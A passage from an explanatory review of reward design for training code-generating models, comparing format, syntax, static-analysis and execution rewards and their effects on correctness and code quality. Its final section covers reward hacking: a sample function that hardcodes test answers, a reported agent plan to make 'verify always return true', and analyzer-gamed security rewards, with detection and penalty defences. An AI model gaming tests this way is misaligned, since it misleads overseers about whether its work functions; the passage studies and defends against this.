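- **Static checking**: Pylint grades the code if it parses.
- **Execution**: the code passes its tests.

They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two write code from left to right, and the other two are diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill it in over several steps. The table shows the change in pass@1, in percentage points, averaged over the study's five benchmarks. The averages are calculated from the study's individual scores.

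| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder (diffusion) | Dream-Coder (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | −0.7 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Syntax | +0.3 | −0.2 | −8.8 | −0.2 |
| Similarity | −1.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Static checking | −1.1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Execution | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 |

Static checking has the best average on three of the four models, which is surprising for a reward that has no information about the right answers. Most of the differences are small, though. One task on HumanEval is worth 0.6 points, and two of the five benchmarks use the same HumanEval problems with different tests. On Seed-Coder, static checking and execution are nearly tied.

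The syntax reward did the most damage, lowering DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 49.4%, perhaps because the model learned narrow ways to produce code that parses. Combining rewards didn't reliably help either. With format and execution rewards together, DiffuCoder scored 47.6%, lower than with either alone. Introducing the rewards in stages, each starting only after the model did well on the previous one, recovered most of the loss.

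Ouyang and colleagues measured only correctness, so the study doesn't show whether the Pylint reward led to more readable code. It also isn't clear why a reward without tests produced trivial programs in REAL's early experiments but not in this study.

Speed is the clearest benefit. Compared with simple text checks, rewards that ran the code roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models, while static analysis added little. But some analyzers are slow to start, so PurpCode packed many programs into one request, as if they were files in a single repository, and could check thousands in under a minute. A team that does this with Pylint should turn off its duplicate-code check, which would report different answers to the same task as copies.

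### Do the gains reach independent measures?

Robeyns and Aitchison asked people to compare programs from two versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, one trained with the quality term and one without. The raters saw the programs in random order and didn't know which model had written them. They preferred the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 pairs.

This is the best evidence here that a quality reward can improve code in ways people notice. But it comes from one model, and the quality-trained version also passed more tests (69.0% against 56.7%), which may have influenced the raters' choices. In the study's example, the preferred code has type hints and no unused import. The reward's analyzers check both features, and raters can easily spot them.

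Correctness barely changed for Llama 3.2 3B but fell from 30.5% to 21.7% for OLMo 2 1B. The conclusion that quality improved "without any degradation" in correctness therefore holds for at most two of the three models.

Kadam's experiments cover more measures and larger models. He fine-tuned two Gemma 4 models in three ways: on filtered data, on preference pairs of passing programs, and with GRPO. The GRPO reward required a program to pass its tests and have no findings. All the trained models used best-of-4, so the fair comparison is with the original models using best-of-4. The table shows averages calculated from his results for the two models.

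| Measure | Original | Filtered data | Preference pairs | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability findings per thousand lines | 19.9 | 17.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Programs with a security finding | 37.0% | 31.4% | 29.2% | 28.3% |
| Cognitive Complexity per function | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| LLM judge (1 to 5) | 4.38 | 4.46 | 4.35 | 4.48 |
| CWEval, working and secure | 52.9% | 54.7% | 55.6% | 54.7% |
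| BaxBench, working and secure | 38.6% | 37.2% | 37.6% | 38.3% |
| New contest problems solved | 26.6% | 25.6% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Human rating, relative to original | 0 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.07 |

Training with GRPO reduced maintainability findings by about a third. The share of programs with a security finding fell by almost nine percentage points, but this made no clear difference to how many programs survived real attacks on BaxBench. Human ratings rose slightly, well within the margin of error.

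GRPO's only clear gain on an independent measure was a 0.17-point rise in the judge's score for the smaller Gemma model. Judge scores fell with Kadam's analyzer loop but not with GRPO, although the loop left slightly fewer findings on these two models (10.5 per thousand lines). A trained model has already learned to avoid findings when it writes the whole program, which may produce more natural code than a series of patches.

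Fine-tuning also takes time that isn't included in the comparison's four calls. Each of Kadam's runs took between several hours and a few days. Training could still be worthwhile for a company that generates code all day and wants fewer findings, but the table gives little reason to expect more secure or noticeably more readable programs.

Few other studies would reveal a gap like this. Kadam reviewed 124 studies of training methods, and only 15 measured any quality that the method did not target.

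### Code written for the grader

A test gate stops a model from earning quality credit for broken code, but it trusts the tests completely. A shipping function that only looks up the answers to the four public assertions could be written like this:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, country, is_member):
    prices = {
        (2, "DE", False): 6.0,
        (2, "DE", True): 3.0,
        (2, "AT", False): 6.0,
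        (2, "US", False): 15.0,
    }
    return prices[weight_kg, country, is_member]
```

This version gives an error for a three-kilogram parcel, but it passes every test, uses all its arguments and has no findings under the five Pylint rules. Its reward is therefore 1.0 under the sum, the product and the gated sum, the same as Version A's.

An analyzer could search the code for the tests' expected answers, but the search would also match Version A, which contains 3.0 as the American fee per kilogram. Hidden tests remain the better defense, though an agent that can edit files may be able to get around them more directly. Kadam cites a training run of a frontier model in which the agent planned to "circumvent the tests by making verify always return true".

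Security rewards have a similar weakness when they depend on an analyzer. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacking and defending models against each other, compared a static analyzer's results with working exploits on 600 code changes. The analyzer cleared 175 changes, of which 19 (11%) were exploitable. It also flagged 35 that no exploit could trigger. Training a model against the analyzer could raise the 11% figure, because vulnerable code that the analyzer misses gets the same reward as secure code. *Peer Pressure* bases its reward on the exploits instead. This adds little overhead, since the application is already running for the functional tests.

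Another option is to detect cheating and subtract a penalty from the reward. *HACKTRACE* (2026) looks for signs of cheating in a language model's internal activity as the model processes the code. In one check, a simple classifier using these signs scored 0.99 at separating cheating programs from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still reached 0.97 on programs that contained no telltale words such as "hardcode" or "expected".

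The penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating. In one *HACKTRACE* experiment with conflicting tests, a penalty weight of 1 eliminated cheating by the end of training, and 21.3% of programs passed honestly. With a weight of 0.5, 94.8% of the passing programs in an earlier stretch of training were cheats. This may be because the smaller penalty still leaves cheating better rewarded than failing honestly. If the reward for passing is 1 and the detector is certain that a program cheated, a weight of 0.5 leaves the cheat with a reward of 0.5, while an honest program that fails the tests gets 0.
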